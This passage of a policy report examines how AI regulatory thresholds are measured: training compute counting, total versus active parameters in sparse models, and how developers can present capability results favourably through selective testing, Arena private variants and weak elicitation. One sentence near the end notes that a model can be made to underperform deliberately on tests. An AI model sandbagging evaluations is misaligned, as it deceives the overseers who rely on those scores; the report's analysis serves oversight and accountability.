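Recomputation is less controversial. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission both exclude these extra operations, which is reasonable because they don't train the model any further. A company using the hardware method has to subtract recomputation from its chip records, and could subtract too much.

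The Commission increased the permitted error while drafting its rules. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%, the same tolerance as the industry brief. The final guidelines allow an overall error of 30% of the reported figure, partly because developers have to estimate before training ends. A model honestly reported at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

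A developer must report its best judgement of the figure and document its assumptions, so the margin doesn't entitle it to take 30% off. But the total depends on several assumptions, and if three of them are each 8% too low, the total will be 22% too low, which is within the margin. An investigator would have to show that the developer didn't believe those assumptions.

### Which computation counts

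When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, so it hardly mattered how the rules counted the rest. This matters more now because developers use a lot of compute for synthetic data and reasoning training. The table compares the EU's rules for its 10^25 FLOP threshold with California's statute, as reproduced by AGORA, and with two sets of recommendations.

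| Item | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Included, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
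| Discarded runs and experiments | Excluded if only people learned from them | Not mentioned | Discarded versions and branches excluded | Excluded |
| Safety training | Included | Included as fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Included |
| Earlier training of an open model made by others | Included | Included for the model, perhaps not for the developer | Included if several models are combined and trained further | Included; if several models are combined into one sparse model, only the largest |
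| Tolerance | 30% overall error | None stated | Approximations under 5% | Minor items below 20% in total need no detailed tracking |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Under the European rules, a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the computation behind all 100. It need not count the computation behind public synthetic data, which it may be unable to tell apart from other public text. A company could therefore exclude the computation behind its own synthetic data by publishing that data, though its competitors could then use it too. Synthetic data matters only for the 10^25 threshold, because for the lower threshold of 10^23 the European Commission counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters.

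The rules on distillation are more lenient. A developer may leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, even if the developer trained that model itself. Text that the teacher generates for the student still counts as synthetic data.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns from those that work. Producing the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Choosing each practice move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training steps would miss 99.8% of the computation. The ratio is usually less lopsided for language models, but the short formula leaves out their attempts too. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether that covers generating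 the attempts.

Experiments are probably the largest omission from the total. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Denain and Wu, describes how companies test ideas at various scales, generate data and train models they never release before the final training run. The Commission excludes the compute used for such work if the work helped only by teaching the researchers something. If the developer reuses the results directly, for instance by merging an experimental model's weights into the final model, the compute counts.

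California's treatment of open models may leave a gap. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later training. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train it. Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 seems to make the result a frontier model, but neither company seems to be a frontier developer, since neither used more than 10^26 operations itself. A court might read the statute differently.

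### One model, several totals

Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If the developer generated 5 trillion of those tokens with a model of 405 billion parameters, generating them took another 2 × 405 billion × 5 trillion = 4.05 × 10^24 operations. The multiplier is 2 instead of 6 because generating text needs only the forward pass.

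| What goes into the total | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Training the 70-billion-parameter model | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus generating the synthetic text | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| The same, if the developer generated 10 trillion tokens and discarded half | 1.44 × 10^25 |
| First two items, plus training the 405-billion-parameter model | 4.8 × 10^25 |

Every row describes the same model. The European rules give the second total, or the third if half the text went unused. In the second case the model is 3.5% above the threshold. Lowering the estimate of the synthetic text by a tenth reduces the total to 9.9 × 10^24, and publishing the text reduces it to 6.3 × 10^24.

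No recount can get below the first total, because every rule includes the training of the model itself. A developer whose final run takes 3 × 10^25 operations therefore can't get under 10^25 by relabelling its data generation or experiments. Recounting mostly helps models within about a factor of two of the threshold. The exception is the exclusion for teacher models, which in the last row removes 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold.

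### The case for a narrow count

Leaving compute out of the total isn't necessarily gaming, because some exclusions make the figure a better guide to what the model can do. If two companies train identical models but one first spent a year on failed experiments, counting the failures would make its model look more dangerous. Experiments also inform several models at once, and nobody has a good way to divide their compute among those models. Erben and colleagues compare abandoned branches to earlier published research, which also helps a new model but which nobody adds to its compute.

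Practical problems also favour a narrow count. A company that buys synthetic data may not know which model produced it or how much data the seller threw away. The AI Office proposed letting developers use reasonable estimates in such cases, but this favours whoever makes the most convenient estimate. Counting only the compute for data generated in-house would reward companies for buying data elsewhere.

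A broad count could also discourage safety work. If tests for dangerous capabilities counted, a developer slightly below the threshold would have a reason to run fewer of them. The European Commission avoids this by excluding evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But it still counts safety training, so a developer at 9.9 × 10^24 operations could stay under the threshold by skipping planned safety training that would add 2 × 10^23.

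Exempting safety training from the compute total would probably make the threshold easier to game. Training a model on human preferences makes it safer and more useful, so a developer could label almost any late training as safety work. Erben and colleagues advise against the exemption for this reason. Evaluations are easier to exempt because they don't change the model, as long as the developer doesn't train on the results.

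These arguments are much stronger for leaving out failed experiments and tests than for leaving out a teacher model. A student model gets much of its ability from its teacher, and a company that trained the teacher itself knows how much compute that used. The best argument for leaving out the teacher is that counting all of its compute would overstate the student's ability. In the example, it would raise the total more than fourfold for a model that might be considerably weaker than its teacher.

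### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

A narrow count can mislead people even when the developer explains it. In December 2024 the DeepSeek-V3 technical report put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The figure covered pretraining, an extension to longer texts and post-training. DeepSeek stated alongside the figure that it excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also didn't show what the company had paid for its chips or staff.

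A month later, many commentators repeated the $5.6 million figure as the price of building a leading AI model. Critics replied that DeepSeek had spent vastly more, and the research firm SemiAnalysis put its spending on hardware well above $500 million. Both figures can be right, because the first covers the use of about 2,000 chips for a few months and the second covers the purchase of all the company's equipment. The critics were right that nobody could build DeepSeek-V3 from scratch for $5.6 million, but those who accused DeepSeek of hiding the other costs were unfair, because its paper listed what the figure excluded.

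DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold of 10^25. A total that also counted work outside the final run would pass the threshold if that work used about twice as much compute as the run itself. That is quite possible, because final runs are a minority of research spending at the companies Denain and Wu describe.

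### Lines set in dollars

California's vetoed SB 1047 combined its compute threshold with a $100 million cost threshold. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, developers would have assessed the cost themselves, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. DeepSeek priced its chips in a similar way.

What a threshold set in dollars covers depends on the rental price of chips. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, which costs $139 million at $2 per hour and $97 million at $1.40. A developer near the threshold could try to get under it without changing the model, either by using the lowest average price it can defend or by waiting for prices to fall.

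Revenue is harder to misstate, because auditors and tax authorities already check it. A developer has more scope to change who earns the money and when. SB 53's $500 million threshold also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. Under the statutory definition, that depends on control, so a large technology company could presumably hold a large minority stake in a start-up without its revenue being added to the start-up's. A developer could also keep most sales out of its own accounts by letting an independent partner sell its model and charging the partner only a licence fee.

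Because the test uses sales from the previous calendar year, a company with $400 million in sales in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028. A company that expected to finish the year slightly above the threshold could gain another year by delaying a few contracts.

Companies can also lobby to change a threshold. According to the California State Assembly, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was being considered, one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Developers with revenue between those amounts were freed from the heavier duties without having to change their accounting.

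Revenue also has little to do with what a model can do. A laboratory funded by investors could train a model with 10^27 operations, ten times California's compute threshold, and sell nothing. Unless its affiliates had enough revenue, it would face only the lighter duties without having to game the rules.

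## How big is a sparse model?

The short formula for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, but the largest open-weight models now have two parameter counts, the number stored and the much smaller number used on each token. For Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, the number stored is about 32 times the number used on each token. Using the smaller count in the formula puts the model well under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while using the larger count puts it far over.

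### How a token reaches its experts

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to the others in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with many parallel ones, called experts. As *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes, a small component called the router scores every expert for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, so different tokens may go to different experts. The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

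According to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), 60 of the model's 61 layers have 384 experts each. In each of those layers, a router picks 8 of the 384 for each token, and one extra expert processes every token. The published dimensions imply about 44 million parameters per expert, so the 23,040 experts that the routers choose from hold about 1.01 trillion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters. Each token passes through only 480 of these experts, which hold 21 billion parameters. Attention, the extra experts and the other parts that every token uses bring the active total to 32.6 billion.

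### What each size predicts

Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, because different tokens use different experts and an operator has to keep all of them in memory. If a computer processes 100 tokens together and each is routed to experts at random, a formula in *Inference economics of language models* (2025) implies that about 88% of K2's experts will be in use. At one byte per parameter, K2 needs 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to store its parameters.

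Active parameters determine the computation per token, and therefore much of the cost of running the model. K2 performs about 65 billion operations for each token it reads or writes, two for every active parameter.

A sparse model's factual knowledge depends more on its total parameters than on its active parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models up to 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Among sparse models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. Reasoning depends more on computation. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models using more experts per token reasoned better than models using fewer with the same pretraining loss.

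Three DeepSeek models from 2026 show the difference. Their scores come from AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, which reproduces DeepSeek's model card. SimpleQA-Verified tests factual recall, BigCodeBench tests programming, and CyberGym tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | SimpleQA-Verified | BigCodeBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
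| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 30.1 | 56.8 | 76.7 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 42.3 | 60.6 | 88.1 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 55.2 | 59.2 | 83.3 |

Factual recall rises with total size, but V4.1-Flash is better at hacking than V4-Pro with about a third as many parameters, whether total or active. V4.1-Flash came out five months later, with a new design and new training data. A regulator worried about cyberattacks who ranked the two models by parameter count would have put them in the wrong order.

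### Kimi K2 and the European line

K2's pretraining used 15.5 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP,

less than a third of the European line. With total parameters, it gives 9.7 × 10^25, or 9.3 × 10^25 if one rounds the size to an even trillion. That is more than nine times the line.

The lower figure is correct. Training compute is a count of operations, and an expert performs none for a token that the router doesn't send to it. The backward pass, which works out how the parameters should change, also skips that expert. Chip records would support the lower figure too, since at 40% utilisation the lower total takes about 2 million H100 hours and the higher one takes 67 million.

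Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters. The European Commission's guidelines use total parameters in the short formula, but only for "some dense" models. For other designs, the guidelines call for multiplying the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which again means counting only active parameters. A developer that counts this way is following the rule rather than gaming it.

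The figure of 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP covers only pretraining. Moonshot also had a model rephrase some of the training text, generated practice tasks and used reinforcement learning, all of which can count toward the European total. These steps would have had to use more than twice as much compute as pretraining for K2 to exceed the European threshold.

Some new designs have more than one active parameter count. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters on each token of a prompt and 16 billion on each token it writes. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* explains that the prompt runs through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers. Training uses all 40 because the model has to predict every next token, so 16 billion is the right figure for estimating training compute. With 45 trillion training tokens, that gives 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could halve its total by using the publicized figure of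 8 billion, which is accurate only for prompts.

### How much capability do extra experts add?

The 32-fold gap between K2's two totals greatly exaggerates what sparsity does for capability. A better measure is how much compute a sparser model saves in reaching the same loss. Moonshot tested this in small training runs of roughly 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP. It kept 8 experts active and varied how many the router could choose from, so the active size stayed about the same. More experts consistently lowered the loss. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with 48 times as many experts as it activates needed less compute than denser versions:

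| Experts in total for each active one | Compute needed, relative to a ratio of 48 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.69 times |
| 16 | 1.39 times |
| 32 | 1.15 times |
| 48 | 1 |

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sparsity at fixed training compute. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active ones and lower loss. A model with fewer active parameters uses less compute per token, so it can train on more text with the same total compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at five compute budgets.

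It is less certain whether the saving carries over to runs thousands of times larger. Abnar and colleagues saw no sign that it shrank as training compute grew. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggests that adding experts can change the constants in a scaling law more than its exponents, which would make the saving roughly the same percentage at any scale.

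On some tasks, sparse models also improve less than their lower loss suggests. Abnar and colleagues found that, at equal loss, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, possibly because they compute less per token. Letting models write out their reasoning, which adds computation, helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar active size.

A developer might be able to get under a compute threshold by making its model sparser. Suppose it had planned a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP with 8 experts for each active one. If the small-scale result holds, raising the ratio to 48 would give the same loss for 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. The regulator would receive an accurate compute figure, but the model would be about as capable as the one originally planned.

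A sparse design is poor evidence that a developer was trying to avoid a threshold, because sparse models give developers more capability for their money even without a rule. Developers have also already made most of the possible savings in compute. DeepSeek-V3 had a ratio of 32 total experts to each active one in 2024, and K2 raised it to 48, which saved only 13% of the compute. The newer Kimi K3 has a ratio of 56, with 16 of 896 experts active, according to Kimi, Moonshot's model brand. Higher ratios make a model harder to run, which is why Moonshot stopped at 48 for K2. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that sparse models also overfit more when developers repeat training data, so they need more fresh text.

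### If the line were a parameter count

The choice between total and active parameters matters far more when the law counts parameters directly. The table applies two hypothetical thresholds, 600 billion total parameters and 50 billion active parameters, to three current open-weight models and one older dense model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the figures for A.X K2, a model from South Korea's SK Telecom.

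| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Over 600 billion total? | Over 50 billion active? | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense, 2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | No | Yes | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | Yes | No | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 or 748 billion | 16 billion | Depends on the count | No | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Yes | Yes | Over 10^25 if trained on more than 16 trillion tokens |

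The threshold on total size would cover A.X K2 but not Llama, even though Llama took more than 20 times as much compute to train. The threshold on active size would not cover two recent models that are much more capable than Llama.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, or 748 billion counting its lookup tables, a feature called Engram. The model consults a few table entries for each token. DeepSeek (2026) gave only the smaller total when it announced the model and didn't mention the tables. There is a technical case for leaving them out, since operators can keep them in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on its AI chips (LMSYS, 2026). But if regulation applied above 600 billion parameters, the model would be covered only if the tables counted.

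Other developers make similar exclusions. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 75 sparse open-weight models and notes what some headline figures omit. The 125 billion usually quoted for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next leaves out 51 billion parameters in a similar kind of table and 4 billion in a part that predicts several tokens at once. Including both would raise the total by 44%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, or 304 billion with an optional module that speeds up its output, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

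The active count also depends on which parameters are included. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) counts only the experts that the router selects and leaves out attention, embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and any experts that process every token. That suits a paper about compressing experts, but it would cut K2's active size from 32.6 billion to 21 billion. The paper also compares methods that delete a quarter of a model's experts after training. Deleting a quarter of K2's experts would cut its total to about 790 billion and leave its active size unchanged. How much ability the model kept would depend on which experts were deleted.

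Companies currently have more reason to advertise a large total than to hide it. Kimi (2026) introduced K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted that the company had not yet disclosed the number of active parameters. A legal threshold on total size would reverse that incentive, and the lookup tables and optional modules would be the easiest parts to leave out of the count.

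### Which size do the rules mean?

The EU's rules mostly don't specify whether a sparse model's size means its total or active parameters. Recital 98 of the AI Act mentions models with "at least a billion of parameters", and Annex XII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to tell companies that build on their models "the architecture and number of parameters". The natural reading of both is the total. The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's code of practice has a field for the total number of parameters, to two significant figures, but none for active parameters.

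The AI Office can still work out the number of active parameters from other answers on the form, which asks for training compute and the number of training tokens. Dividing K2's 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP by six times 15.5 trillion tokens gives about 32 billion active parameters. The form also asks how much computation the model needs for a sample task. If that task were generating 100,000 tokens, K2 should need about 6.5 × 10^15 FLOP. A developer that misstated one of these numbers would have to adjust the others to match, though the AI Office sees the answers only if it asks for them.

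The Commission replaced recital 98's figure of one billion parameters with 10^23 FLOP. As a side effect, small sparse models can train on more data than dense models of the same total size before crossing the threshold. ZAYA1-8B has 8.4 billion parameters in total and 760 million active ones, so it exceeds recital 98's figure only if inactive parameters count. It would need 22 trillion tokens of training to cross 10^23 FLOP, compared with 2 trillion for a dense model with 8.4 billion parameters.

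### Would a dense-equivalent size help?

A regulator could try to combine the two counts by asking how large a dense model would have to be to perform as well, but there is no agreed conversion. One rule of thumb takes the geometric mean of the total and active sizes, which gives 184 billion for K2. Putting that in the compute formula gives 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, over the European threshold. Moonshot's experiments imply a much smaller adjustment. A model with 8 experts for each active one would have needed 1.69 times K2's compute to perform as well, or 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the threshold. That comparison is with a less sparse model rather than a dense one, but a developer would have good reason to prefer the lower estimate.

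The answer also depends on which ability is tested. A sparse model may match a very large dense model at recalling facts but only a much smaller one at reasoning, so whoever chose the test would largely determine how big the model was judged to be.

Outsiders can use Li's factual questions to estimate a model's size without the developer's help. Li calibrated the method on 93 open-weight models of known size, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. But the 90% range extends by a factor of about three in each direction, so a model estimated at 600 billion parameters could have 200 billion or 1.8 trillion. A developer could also lower the estimate by training its model to decline obscure questions, since Li counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The method is too imprecise to determine which side of a threshold a model falls on, though it could expose a closed model whose declared total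 parameter count was ten times too low.

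## How can capability results be made to look favourable?

A model's test score depends partly on what the testers ask and how much help they give the model. Its parameters, by contrast, are fixed once training ends, although a developer can argue about which ones to include in a total. Developers want high scores in coding and mathematics because these attract customers. They may want low scores in designing pathogens or breaking into computers, because a high score can put a model over a capability threshold. The developer must then add safeguards or, if it planned to publish the weights, perhaps give up the release.

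It is hard to make one model look capable to customers and weak on tests of dangerous skills. A company that advertises record programming scores will have trouble persuading anyone that the same model is bad at finding flaws in software, since the two skills overlap. The company has more room to understate the model's ability in biology, because most customers never ask about it.

Outsiders check high scores much more thoroughly than low ones. Customers soon notice if a model sold as an excellent programmer writes poor code. Few people could tell if a developer had understated a model's ability to help make a pathogen, and some of those who find out may be misusing it. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. Solving a hard problem unaided shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers allowed too few attempts or left out a useful tool.

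### The choices open to a developer

None of the choices below requires a false number.

| Choice | To look capable | To look safe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Pick tasks close to what the model trained on | Leave out the tasks closest to real harm |
| Elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance | Allow many attempts, good tools and long reasoning | Stop after a modest effort |
| Model version | Enter a variant tuned to the test | Test a version that lacks the latest improvements |
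| Timing | Wait until the model is at its best | Test early and don't repeat the test |
| Threshold | Compare the model with weak rivals | Set the line high or word it vaguely |
| Publication | Publish the best result | Publish the most reassuring result |

The choice of test alone can change how big an advance looks. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes Model 2, a system the company keeps for internal use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, Anthropic's composite benchmark index, which would be about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, while the earlier Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic reported both results, but if it had published only the index, Model 2 would have looked like a routine update.

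Capability results can look favourable because of when they were measured, just as American air was cleaner on the days when pollution monitors were running. The August report covers Anthropic's models as they stood on July 15. Mowshowitz says a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

### Many private tests, one public score

The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns high scores. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, on a scale like the one used for chess players. Ignoring ties, a model that is d points ahead of another should win this share of their contests:

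1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million contests between models on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had entered several unreleased variants of a model under false names, checked their scores and published only one. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for images had 16 more from Meta. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

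Picking the best of many variants raises the published score even if all of them are equally good, because each score includes some luck. To test this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model made by Cohere, the company where many of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

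| Comparison | Gap in points | Share of contests the higher scorer should win |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's estimate of the gain from 50 private tests | 11 | 51.6% |
| Two identical copies | 17 | 52.4% |
| Two variants of one model | 38 | 55.4% |
| Simulated gain from 20 variants | About 50 | 57.1% |
| Simulated gain from 10 variants | About 100 | 64.0% |

The last two rows can't come from the same simulation, since testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain. The paper gives the larger figure in a summary of findings and the smaller in the main text. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 20 about 1.9. The larger figure therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the smaller implies about 27.

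Arena made much the same objection in its reply, saying that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ and that the researchers had chosen that number arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also said that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

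Arena is probably right about the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 6 points in a model's score, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. That is close to Arena's own figure, which suggests that its estimate covers little except luck. Real variants also differ in tone, length and formatting, and a developer that tests dozens of them can find the one that voters like best. New votes won't remove this advantage. Arena regards this testing as a service because it helps developers find their best model, but a variant that voters prefer need not be any better at reasoning or programming.

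Contests also give developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions meant to imitate Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena replied that the result is not evidence about Arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge. That goes too far, because the paper reports a correlation of 98.6% between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings. Still, nobody has shown that the same training would double a model's win rate with human voters.

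The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as Arena's systems could handle. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so some developers presumably hadn't learned this from the earlier policy. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, so its researchers had an interest in the outcome, which they disclosed.

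### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but many users assumed it was the released model. The released model gave shorter answers and lacked the leaderboard version's lively, emoji-filled style.

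Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could compare the answers. It said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was a custom model optimised for human preference. Arena then tested the released version, and AINews reported that it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta had described the experimental variant as optimised for conversation, and told TechCrunch that it often tries different variants.

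Meta used a high score from one model to promote the launch of another. The evidence of selective presentation is strong because outsiders could test both versions. Meta didn't invent the result, since the votes were real and the label was accurate, though incomplete. But a reader who saw only the ranking would have badly overestimated the model Meta was giving away.

### What Arena has changed since

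Arena's rules now make it much harder to enter one model and release another. The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* lets a developer show a score before the public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. The model must also stay available to Arena for at least 30 days.

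Arena's rules also address lucky scores. In 2025 Arena planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, marks every score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, however few variants the developer tested. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from the contests. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost disappeared from the contests, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

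"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, but Arena did not adopt this. Developers may still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variant they don't like, though they can't withdraw a public model once testing has begun. A company can therefore still choose the variant that voters prefer, as long as it releases that variant.

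Arena also now has more to lose by annoying developers. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. The customers presumably include companies on the leaderboard, which gives Arena a conflict of interest like that of an auditor whose client can switch auditors.

### How effort changes a low score

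A developer that wants a low score can give the model fewer attempts. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a test computer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its success rate is 2% if the test allows one attempt, but 87% if the test allows 100 and counts any success, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.98^100, or 13%. Both results are accurate, but only the second would exceed a threshold of 50%.

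The more useful result depends on the kind of misuse. A hacker can usually see straight away whether an attack has worked and tell the model to try again, so the higher success rate, which allows repeated attempts, is more realistic. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might need weeks to discover a mistake, so the success rate on the first attempt matters more.

Experiments on general abilities suggest that the effort put into testing can make a large difference to the results. If Pistillo and Villalobos are right about how far extra computation per request can replace training compute, a test that allows only short answers could make a model look like one trained with a hundredth of the compute. Testing a model before its reasoning training could also miss much of what the finished model can do. These estimates rest mainly on mathematics, coding and general knowledge,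 and the effect on a dangerous ability could be larger or smaller.

The problem is worst for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them after release. A developer that tests only the version it publishes learns what an ordinary user can do with it, but a skilled group might make the model much more capable by fine-tuning it on its own data.

Developers can also make a model deliberately underperform on a test, so a low score doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

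### A threshold at twice the old pace

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the test. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. SiliconANGLE describes it as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to contribute. To apply it, the company has to decide how to measure progress, which period to use as the baseline, and how much of any increase to attribute to AI.

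In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

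The outside evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

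Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, so it would be unfair to call it false, but it left out a doubt that readers needed because the estimate was so close to the threshold. This is the clearest example here of a developer presenting an uncertain result on a risk threshold in the more reassuring way, and it became known only because an outsider had read both versions.

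Companies can also rewrite a threshold before a model reaches it. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons has narrowed and now covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts. He considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about leaving out other routes to a weapon. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he expects that Anthropic or its rivals would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He also expects that they would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically had not. If he is right, the written threshold does little to constrain the company's judgement in either case.

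### Honest mistakes and worn-out tests

Developers can produce flattering reports without trying to mislead. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) published a review of the report in May, criticising the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

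One miscounted answer in a small survey could easily be an accident, and nothing in METR's summary suggests otherwise. METR concluded that Anthropic's published evidence was inadequate, but still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly because METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields.

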